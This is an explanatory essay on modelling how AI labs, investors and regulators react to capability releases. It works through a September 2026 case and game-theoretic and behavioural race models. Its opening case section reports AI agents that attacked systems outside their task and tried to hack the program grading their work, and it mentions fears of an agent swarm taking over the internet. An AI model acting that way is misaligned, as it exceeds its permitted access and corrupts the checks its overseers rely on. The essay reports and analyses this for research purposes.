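# Modelling how AI developers, regulators and investors respond to rapid capability change

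## The actors, the question and the two kinds of model

When a company releases an AI model clearly stronger or cheaper than earlier ones, rival developers decide whether to speed up, investors decide what the companies are now worth, and officials decide whether to step in. These decisions affect when the next strong model arrives and what rules apply to it. The trigger, called a *capability release*, can be the model's public launch or credible news of it. Economists and management scientists have two broad ways to forecast the reactions. They can work out each actor's best move, assuming that all the others are also making their best moves. Or they can write down the simple rules that companies, investors and agencies seem to follow in practice and simulate the results.

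### September 2026

Both approaches can be applied to a case from the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, asked his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Since about the summer, AI systems had been speeding up the building of their own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

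Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had. His plan would first give evaluators the access an employee has, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two need rival companies and governments to join. The term comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

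Rivals answered Amodei's essay within days. Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body. These replies required little of them, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

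On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

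1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks that those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

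The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the pact "morally binding". It contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. It also doesn't limit the speed of development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan concludes from a game-theoretic model that the pact will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

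Within seventeen days, a call to slow down had become a promise to audit, a change that a forecaster would have wanted to predict.

### What there is to predict

A forecaster modelling developers wants to predict their release dates, their spending on computing and research, and their effort on safety. These can move in opposite directions inside one company. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet on the day of the Accord, OpenAI unveiled a set of products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Safety effort is the hardest of the three to observe, and the Accord will not help much because it does not oblige anyone to publish audit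 results.

For investors, the quantities are funding and prices, and Basu's account of 29 September includes both. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A forecaster needs to know whether safety news changes these figures, and by how much.

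For regulators, the timing of rules matters as much as their content. A forecast that binding rules will come some day is of little use to a company planning its next training run. The US government had acted quickly that summer. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported in July, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had triggered the earlier restrictions. Two months later, in September, the same government settled for self-policing, which a forecast that simply extrapolated from the summer would have missed.

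### Two ways to model the same month

In a *rational-actor model*, each actor chooses the action that best serves its goals, given correct beliefs about the others. The modeller specifies who the actors are, what they can do, what they know and what they want, then looks for an *equilibrium*: a set of strategies from which no actor gains by changing its own alone. If every lab is racing, and any lab that slowed down alone would only lose customers to the others, then racing is an equilibrium, even if all the labs would rather slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees describe this pressure on each company not to slow down on its own.

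Economists applied this question to the September case almost immediately. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold moves forward at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if, from any point the firms have reached, neither can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own.

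A modeller of this kind would ask whether any signatory to the Accord could profit by cutting corners while the others complied. If so, and if nobody would notice or punish it, the modeller would forecast that the promise will erode. The modeller would also ask what price investors would pay, given expected profits and the risk of disaster, and which rule would best serve the White House's aims, given how the labs would respond to it. The leaders' public statements matter little in this analysis, except where they change what others know or can check.

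In a *behavioural model*, actors follow *decision rules*, simple rules that turn a few observed signals into an action. The modeller bases these rules on how people and organisations have been seen to act. OpenAI's actions over the summer suggest one such rule, which is to stop training and look for the cause if its own agents break into someone else's systems. The modeller would also ask whether investors read the risk warnings or mostly follow recent growth, and which signals get the White House's attention. Trump's remark about the contest with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser", in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, suggests that China's position is one of those signals and may outweigh a security incident.

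Both kinds of modeller could start from the same statement, such as Anthropic's expectation, quoted in a Lawfare article, that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A rational-actor modeller checks whether Anthropic would still want to do this once its rivals had stopped and it could take the lead. A behavioural modeller treats the statement as a candidate rule and looks for evidence of whether the company has ever behaved that way, what it would accept as verification, and how many months it would take to react. For either modeller, a stated intention is weak evidence on its own, and OpenAI's pause is better evidence because the company actually did it.

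### Bounded rationality

The case for the behavioural approach goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. The idea is now called *bounded rationality*, meaning sensible choice under limits of information, time and calculation. McSweeney, in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, dates the name to a book that Simon published in 1957. A lab is boundedly rational, for example, when it ships a model because the model has passed the tests that staff had time to run, without knowing what every rival will do next.

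Simon objected that the standard theory of choice requires too much of people. They must know every possible outcome, rank them all consistently and attach a probability to each. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is complex.

The paper's example is the sale of a house. Offers arrive day by day, and each day the seller sets a price above which to accept. The best price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and making the best choices afterwards, so the seller has to work backwards from the last day. Suppose that a sale at $14,000 is certain on the last day, and that before then one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. The day before the last, the seller should accept anything above $14,000. There is a 60% chance of such an offer, at an average of $17,000, and a 40% chance of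 having to sell for $14,000 the next day, so the expected price is $15,800. Two days before the last, the seller should therefore hold out for $15,800, and three days before, for about $16,700. The arithmetic is easy only because the seller in the example knows the odds of every future offer. Simon's ordinary seller doesn't know them, and instead starts with a high price and moves it up or down as offers come in, until one clears it.

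A lab deciding when to release an AI system faces a harder version of the same problem. Waiting gives it more time for safety tests but also gives rivals a chance to release first. The best date depends on how likely each rival is to release on any given date, and nobody outside those companies knows these probabilities.

Two of Simon's simplifications can be used almost directly as decision rules. In the first, the chooser classes each result as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and takes the first option whose results are all satisfactory. Option *a* is acceptable if *V*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *k*ᵢ for every *i*, where the *V*s are the results that matter and the *k*s are the minimum levels, which Simon called aspiration levels. For a lab, the results might be the new model's lead over its rivals, its score on safety tests and its profit per user. The lab doesn't have to decide how much safety a point of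 lead is worth. In the second simplification, the minimum levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. By this rule, a lab that keeps missing its own safety bar while competitors release models would tend to lower the bar.

A rational-actor model might well predict the same slide, because of competitive pressure, so the two approaches can agree about direction. Rational-actor models also do not require actors to know everything. Fudenberg and Koh also examine firms that can hide new capabilities for a while, but these firms still understand the game and reason correctly about each other's strategy. Simon's choosers need not do either. Simon conceded that the two kinds of model are not sharply separated, since people may set their aspiration levels with some care, and a rule of thumb can be a good approximation to the best choice.

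### Stocks, flows, feedback and delay

Simon's rules cover one chooser at a time. To study how several choosers react to each other over months, modellers often use *system dynamics*, a kind of simulation Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and found that they produced the swings even without the business cycle. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, later made the link to Simon explicit. In a well-known model of Forrester's, each decision uses only a little of the available information and handles it by rule of thumb, so the model assumes bounded rationality even if its builder doesn't say so.

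A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the knowledge that lets a lab make its models safe. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock changes, such as the knowledge that a month of safety research adds. Gan's model includes this stock and flow, though it belongs to the rational-actor family. At the baseline level of effort the flow is 0.086 units a month. A year at that rate adds about 1.03 units, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The numbers are illustrative, fitted to a scenario, but they show why modellers keep track of stocks, since safety work done now continues to protect later models after the work stops.

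*Reinforcing feedback* is a loop in which a change leads to more of the same, as when a stronger model helps its makers build an even stronger one. In Gan's scenario, AI research takes 18 months to go from automating software engineers' work to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it reaches the halfway mark only after about 15 months. *Balancing feedback* is a loop that counteracts a change, as when a breach by OpenAI's agents led the company to pause training. A *delay* is the time between a cause and its effect, such as the wait between ordering computing capacity and being able to use it.

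Regulation has delays too. Anthropic backed state transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026, but Amodei later argued in an essay that the risks had already outgrown them and called for compulsory technical testing like that used in aviation.

Both kinds of loop were running in September 2026. Capital was flowing to companies with stronger models, which lets them build even stronger ones, and incidents were creating pressure for restraint. Rational-actor models can also include feedback, as Gan's does, but behavioural modellers do not assume that the actors see the loops they are part of. For example, a company may order computing capacity based on current demand without considering what its rivals have ordered.

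### What the existing models leave out

Few published models cover developers, investors and regulators together. Gan's model has only labs. Its computing capacity grows at a fixed rate, so investors cannot cut or increase funding, and the Accord enters only through what it might do to the labs' safety effort. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and a safety threshold that advances at a constant speed, so neither a new law nor a bad incident can affect it. These simplifications are reasonable for the questions these economists asked, but they hold constant the things that investors and regulators would change.

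Anyone who wants to model developers, regulators and investors together therefore has to borrow rules of behaviour from industries with a longer record, where researchers have watched managers order stock, investors chase growth and agencies respond to accidents. Borrowing them requires care, because the form of a rule may carry over to AI when its speed does not. General Electric's hiring rules played out over three years, while Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months.

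## Setting the benchmark: what rational-actor models predict

A behavioural model of AI labs is worth building only if it forecasts better than a simpler alternative, and the obvious alternative is a rational-actor model. Economists and AI researchers have built several such models of AI races, which serve as the benchmark. However, these models differ on points that are important for forecasting, such as whether more danger slows a race down.

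### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

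Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. Losing the race is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1, and a team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

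If every team can see everyone's capability, only the top two matter. To win, the second team must set its safety below the leader's level *s* by at least Δ, the capability gap between them. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team stops competing once *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that to 60%.

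This version of the model predicts that a capability release will make the leader less careful if it shows a rival close behind, and more careful if it extends the leader's advantage. It also implies that making capabilities public raises the risk. For two teams with μ = *e* = 1, the risk averaged over all the capabilities they might have rises from 50% to 67%.

Modellers can also use the same equations to forecast the effect of a policy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every lab to donate a share of any enormous profits. The pledge shrinks the gap between winning and losing, so it works like a cut in enmity. If labs pledge half and regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to 0.625 of its earlier value, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32.

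### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits a limited budget between safety and speed, and spending more on speed improves its chance of getting there first. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so dividing the same industry resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the risk of doom when it does.

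In the model, reaching AGI has positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda's explanation, given to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, is that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Two firms can race to build AGI, a prize worth 10, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 100. The winner expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A firm that drops out still faces the catastrophe its rival may cause, and expects −20. A firm that stays in has an even chance of winning, so it expects −16. It therefore stays in, although both firms would be better off if neither had started.

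In this model, giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. To predict how a cap on computing capacity would affect that risk, a forecaster first needs to know whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number.

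*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds a range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", in which firms race to deploy even though they expect a loss. A larger potential catastrophe widens this region rather than deterring the race.

### When labs could slow down together

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. The *capability frontier* is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. The safety threshold advances at speed *g*, which is below the firms' top speed of 1, so a firm that races will always outpace it.

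Once the frontier passes the threshold, disaster occurs at a *hazard rate* (a probability per unit of time) that rises or stays level as the frontier gets further ahead. Firms' existing models still create risk during a pause, so a pause helps only by giving safety time to catch up. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α > β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

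Suppose that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace at speed *g* forever, they run no risk and their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). Pacing is then worth 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but disaster may end them. The danger changes as the frontier pulls away, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, here called *h*, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth the same. On the same basis, racing is worth 1/[*r* + *h* − (α − β)]. The value of *h* determines which of three regions the industry is in.

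- **Racing only:** *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing is worth more than pacing, and a firm can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, since a firm at top speed never falls behind. No agreement to pace forever can hold.
- **Both:** *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Racing is an equilibrium, and so is pacing.
- **Pacing only:** *h* is above (1 − *g*)α. Pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

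The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. It gives up some growth in either case, but if both slow, it avoids the damage that the other's progress would have done. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so for a given α and *g* the middle region is widest where labs take the most business from each other.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and they set *h* at 0.9. When the firms are tied at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing about 0.345, so both would be 16% better off pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Slowing down reduces its risk for a while, but it loses its lead and ends up racing anyway.

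Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs halve to 0.25 and 0.5, and the industry moves from the middle region to the pacing-only one. Patience and greater danger also favour pacing. Even then, the pacing strategies do not always produce a slowdown. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, firms would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

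Fudenberg and Koh find that danger can stop a race, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that it does not. The difference seems to come mainly from the prize. In the preemption model the winner takes all, which makes waiting nearly worthless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can resume at any time. Part of the disagreement may also be a matter of definition, since a bigger catastrophe makes some profitable races unprofitable. A forecaster who thinks customers will keep switching between labs has reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's model.

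### Two equilibria and no single forecast

In the middle region, labs can restrain themselves, but the model does not predict whether they will. The same two firms, with the same profits and hazard and both reasoning correctly, can end up either pacing or racing. Each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. Neither a slowdown nor a continued race would be evidence against the model, because both are consistent with it.

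If firms can base their choices on the whole history of play, instead of only on current capabilities, there can be more equilibria. Under some conditions, the two firms can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing steadily.

One way to handle multiple equilibria is to forecast only what holds in all of them. Fudenberg and Koh calculate a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every equilibrium if the firms discount the future heavily enough and the threshold moves at more than half of top speed. An insurer might find this ceiling useful, but no one can use it to predict whether a lab will delay its next model.

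The other way is to give each equilibrium a probability, which requires evidence from outside the model. Labs that have always raced have reason to expect more racing. Public statements can also matter more here than elsewhere in rational-actor analysis, because they can change what labs expect of each other without changing anyone's profits. Amodei's September essay and the quick replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis could have worked this way. How labs form expectations is a question about behaviour, so a modeller who assigns these probabilities is already using part of the behavioural approach.

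Nobody knows which region the industry is in. Gan collects estimates of the probability of catastrophe that range from medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers to 75% for full-speed development in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These estimates do not all cover the same period or conditions, but they vary too widely to settle the question.

### Doubting the rival

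In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when a firm suspects that its rival might never stop developing a dangerous technology. In their model, two firms advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

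Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. News that a rival has stopped arrives after a random delay, and each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that races whatever happens. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in certain disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

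Their formulas can be worked through with illustrative values (*r* = 0.1, a hazard of 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25). If news takes two units of time to arrive on average, racing is the only outcome when a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms could either race or stop. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth 10 in these units, while racing forever is worth about 1.2.

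Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always make it easier for firms to stop racing. If two firms each see a 10% chance that the other is rational, they might both stop when the average delay is 2. At a delay of 1.25, they would need to see a chance of about 11%, so racing is the only equilibrium. Below about 0.83, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Shorter delays can make stopping harder because a firm can respond to an agreed stopping date by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and quicker proof makes this more attractive. When the delay is very short, though, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

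The models give three different answers about openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that it raises the risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it helps, because a firm that can hide new capabilities can race undetected and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* the effect depends on trust and on how quickly news arrives. The models differ partly in what information is revealed. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to a slowdown. The evaluators Amodei wants inside the labs would see both, so a forecast of their effect based on only one model is unreliable.

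### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Only Gan's model puts dates on the race. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing capacity to devote to capability research throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab because future profits count for less, and it also improves the lab's odds of winning the market. Gan calls the strength of this second effect *contest sensitivity* (κ) and sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Labs weigh these gains against the benefit of safety research, since an extra month of it makes every later model less dangerous.

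Each of three racing labs gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy the other two labs' stakes. Gan shows that with *N* labs, each will accept another month of delay only if that month cuts cumulative hazard by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, here one half. The threshold is about 8.3%, of which 0.75% comes from the *Nr* term and 7.5% from the contest. If one rule delays all the labs equally, no lab's odds of winning change, and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

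That difference in the tests produces Gan's main result. Racing labs put 50% of their computing capacity into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. Progress continues with this small share because total capacity keeps doubling every six months.

The Accord changes none of the terms in a racing lab's test, so Gan forecasts that it will not slow the race. Audits might still make labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs would respond by raising research to 75%, and risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, risk would be about 4%.

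One lab acting alone also achieves little. If it cut research to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals speed up if the prize is small enough compared with what labs already stand to keep.

The 18-month takeoff is an input to Gan's model rather than a prediction. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's scenario, assumed that labs spend 50% of capacity on research during it, and then solved for the contest sensitivity that would make racing labs choose 50%. Had Gan assumed 25%, the fitted sensitivity would have been 0.061, and for 75% it would have been 0.082. Because the model was fitted to this racing speed, reproducing it cannot count as a success. Gan acknowledges that the same fitting largely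 determines how much of the gap between the two tests is attributed to the contest.

The model does predict how speed would change if other conditions changed. With contest sensitivity held at 0.075, the race would last 27.7 months with two labs and 14.6 with four. With three labs, halving the sensitivity gives 29.4 months and doubling it gives 14.6. Gan did not measure the sensitivity, and if its true value is half the fitted one, the race lasts almost a year longer. The fitting fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. No value of contest sensitivity then makes labs choose 50% speed, because discounting and the danger they impose on others are already enough to make them go faster.

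A forecaster could reverse the procedure by estimating contest sensitivity, or how far a head start shifts the market, from customer numbers and revenue after each capability release. Using that estimate in the model to calculate research spending would make racing speed a genuine forecast.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that labs have a great deal of foresight. The labs know how likely disaster is at each capability level and consider the entire future. Gan's labs also know exactly when each research share would get them to the finish. The models differ more in what labs know about each other and in how they can adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that development has no direct cost.

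| Model | What labs know about each other | When they can change course | Effect of a rival's capability release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, or everyone's capability | Never: each sets its safety once | If capabilities are public, a smaller lead means less safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both capabilities, immediately or after a fixed lag | At any moment | None if both race; if they pace, a follower that draws level slows down too |
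| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped, immediately or after a random delay | Once, by stopping for good | None: only news of a stop matters |
| Gan | Each other's research shares | Never: each sets one share for the whole takeoff | None |

Firms already racing at top speed cannot speed up further when a rival releases a stronger model, so a racing equilibrium predicts no reaction, whereas a behavioural rule such as "speed up when a rival pulls ahead" predicts one. These predictions could be tested using release dates and research spending in the months after a big release.

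Critics often object that no real company reasons like the firms in these models. The usual reply, which many economists associate with Milton Friedman, is that labs only need to act *as if* they had solved the problem, and that a model should be judged by how well it predicts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium without calculating it, as each cuts its safety a little, sees the others do the same and cuts again. Bova and colleagues note that firms also often ignore safety norms in evolutionary game models, where they learn from each other instead of calculating.

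This defence works best when there is time for many small steps, which a takeoff may not allow. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability scale takes about three months, perhaps a single release cycle. The defence is also weakest in the middle region, where a series of small steps can lead to racing or pacing, depending on where the labs start and how they react to each other.

Since the defence appeals to predictive success, its supporters have to be willing to check the benchmark's predictions against what happens. To test the benchmark fairly, a modeller should fix its parameters before the next capability release, list every equilibrium those parameters allow and state how likely each one is.

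## Writing decision rules for AI developers

A behavioural model needs a rule for how a lab responds to a rival's stronger model, and the rule should be specific enough to turn out wrong. "If a rival's best model leads ours by three points on a public index, release our next one within 30 days" can turn out wrong because it specifies a signal, a threshold, an action and a delay, whereas almost any behaviour would fit "Labs respond to competition".

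### Four candidate rules

Richard Cyert and James March gave the best-known rule of this kind in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers compare results with a target and search for something new to do mainly when results fall short. If the firm's performance *P* is below its target *A*, search effort rises with the gap *A* − *P*. Like Simon's aspiration levels, the target changes over time. Each period it becomes a weighted average of the old target, the firm's own latest result and the results of comparable firms.

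Suppose that a lab's best model scores 60 on some capability index, above both its target and its rivals' average, which are 58. The lab is satisfied until its rivals release stronger models that raise their average to 68. With invented weights of 0.5 on the old target, 0.2 on the lab's own result and 0.3 on the rivals' results, the target rises to 61.4 after one month and 63.1 after two, and levels off at 64.8. The lab's model still scores 60, but that is now almost five points short of the target. The rule therefore predicts a response that builds over several months. Cyert and March also expected firms to look first for solutions close to what they already do. For a lab, that would mean training an existing model further before changing strategy.

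A simpler rule is to match the leader. Let *L* be the best rival's capability, *C* the lab's own and *d* the gap it will tolerate. If *L* − *C* > *d*, the lab speeds up in proportion to the excess. Its response depends only on the current gap, so it reacts in full at once and eases off as soon as the gap falls to *d*. Monthly data on research spending could therefore in principle distinguish it from Cyert and March's firm.

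Labs may also copy more successful labs. In the usual formula, a lab with payoff *f*ᴬ adopts the strategy of another lab with payoff *f*ᴮ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*f*ᴮ − *f*ᴬ))). The number β, called the *intensity of selection*, measures how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. At β = 0, the chance of copying is always 50%. If the other lab's payoff is 10 units higher, the chance is 73% at β = 0.1 and 52% at β = 0.01. OpenAI's release of downloadable models is a possible example of copying. It followed the success of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with weights (trained parameters) that anyone could download. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares OpenAI's move with the way software companies once adopted open-source code.

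The remaining rule concerns safety. If a rival drops a precaution, the lab relaxes its own safeguards by a fraction *k* of the difference: *S*(new) = *S* − *k*(*S* − *R*), where *S* is the lab's level of safeguards and *R* is the rival's lower one. With *k* = 1 the lab falls to the rival's level, and with *k* = 0 it leaves its safeguards unchanged.

### Safe and Unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses the copying rule to model a race. It uses an *evolutionary game model*, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread by imitation and nobody calculates an optimum.

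Pairs of developers race over *W* rounds of work. In each round a developer plays Safe, which costs *c* and moves it one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it *s* steps (*s* > 1). The two share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a prize *B*. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Anyone caught playing Unsafe also loses that round's income. Each developer in a population of 100 follows one of three strategies, which are always Safe, always Unsafe, and *conditionally Safe*, which starts with Safe and then repeats the opponent's last move.

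When the prize is large and close, the income from each round hardly matters. Two Safe developers tie, and each gets half the prize. Two Unsafe developers also tie, but they finish *s* times sooner, so their earnings per round are *s*(1 − *p*) times as high after allowing for the probability *p* of a setback. Developers as a group therefore do better with Safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when *s* = 1.5.

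Imitation has a higher threshold. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a Safe developer earns half the prize against its own kind and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer earns the whole prize against a Safe one and half against its own kind, which is three times as much, and it earns this *s* times faster. So Unsafe spreads unless 3*s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or in other words unless *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5 that is 78%. The two thresholds create three regions:

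- Above 78% risk, Safe play is best for the group and also spreads by imitation. Regulation has nothing to fix.
- Between 33% and 78%, Safe play is best for the group but Unsafe play spreads. At a risk of 60%, all-Unsafe developers earn 40% less than all-Safe ones would, so a rule that enforces safety helps.
- Below 33%, Unsafe play is best for the group and also spreads. Here regulation does harm. At a risk of 20%, developers who always cut corners earn 1.2 times what Safe ones do, and forcing them to play Safe would cost them a sixth of their income.

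The last result depends on Han and colleagues' choice to measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also examine setbacks that spread to other developers, which do not change the boundaries for a short race, but no version of the model includes customers or bystanders. Most of the safety rules that governments consider for AI are meant to protect those people, so the model's results for the low-risk region do not show that such rules would be harmful overall.

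In a race so long that each round's income matters more than the prize, imitation can make developers too cautious. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and a 30% chance per round of being caught, the payoff formulas imply that always-Safe developers displace always-Unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 34%, although the group would earn more from Unsafe play up to about 45%. Between those two levels, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking. Adding competitors widens the middle region of a short race, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer willing to cut corners.

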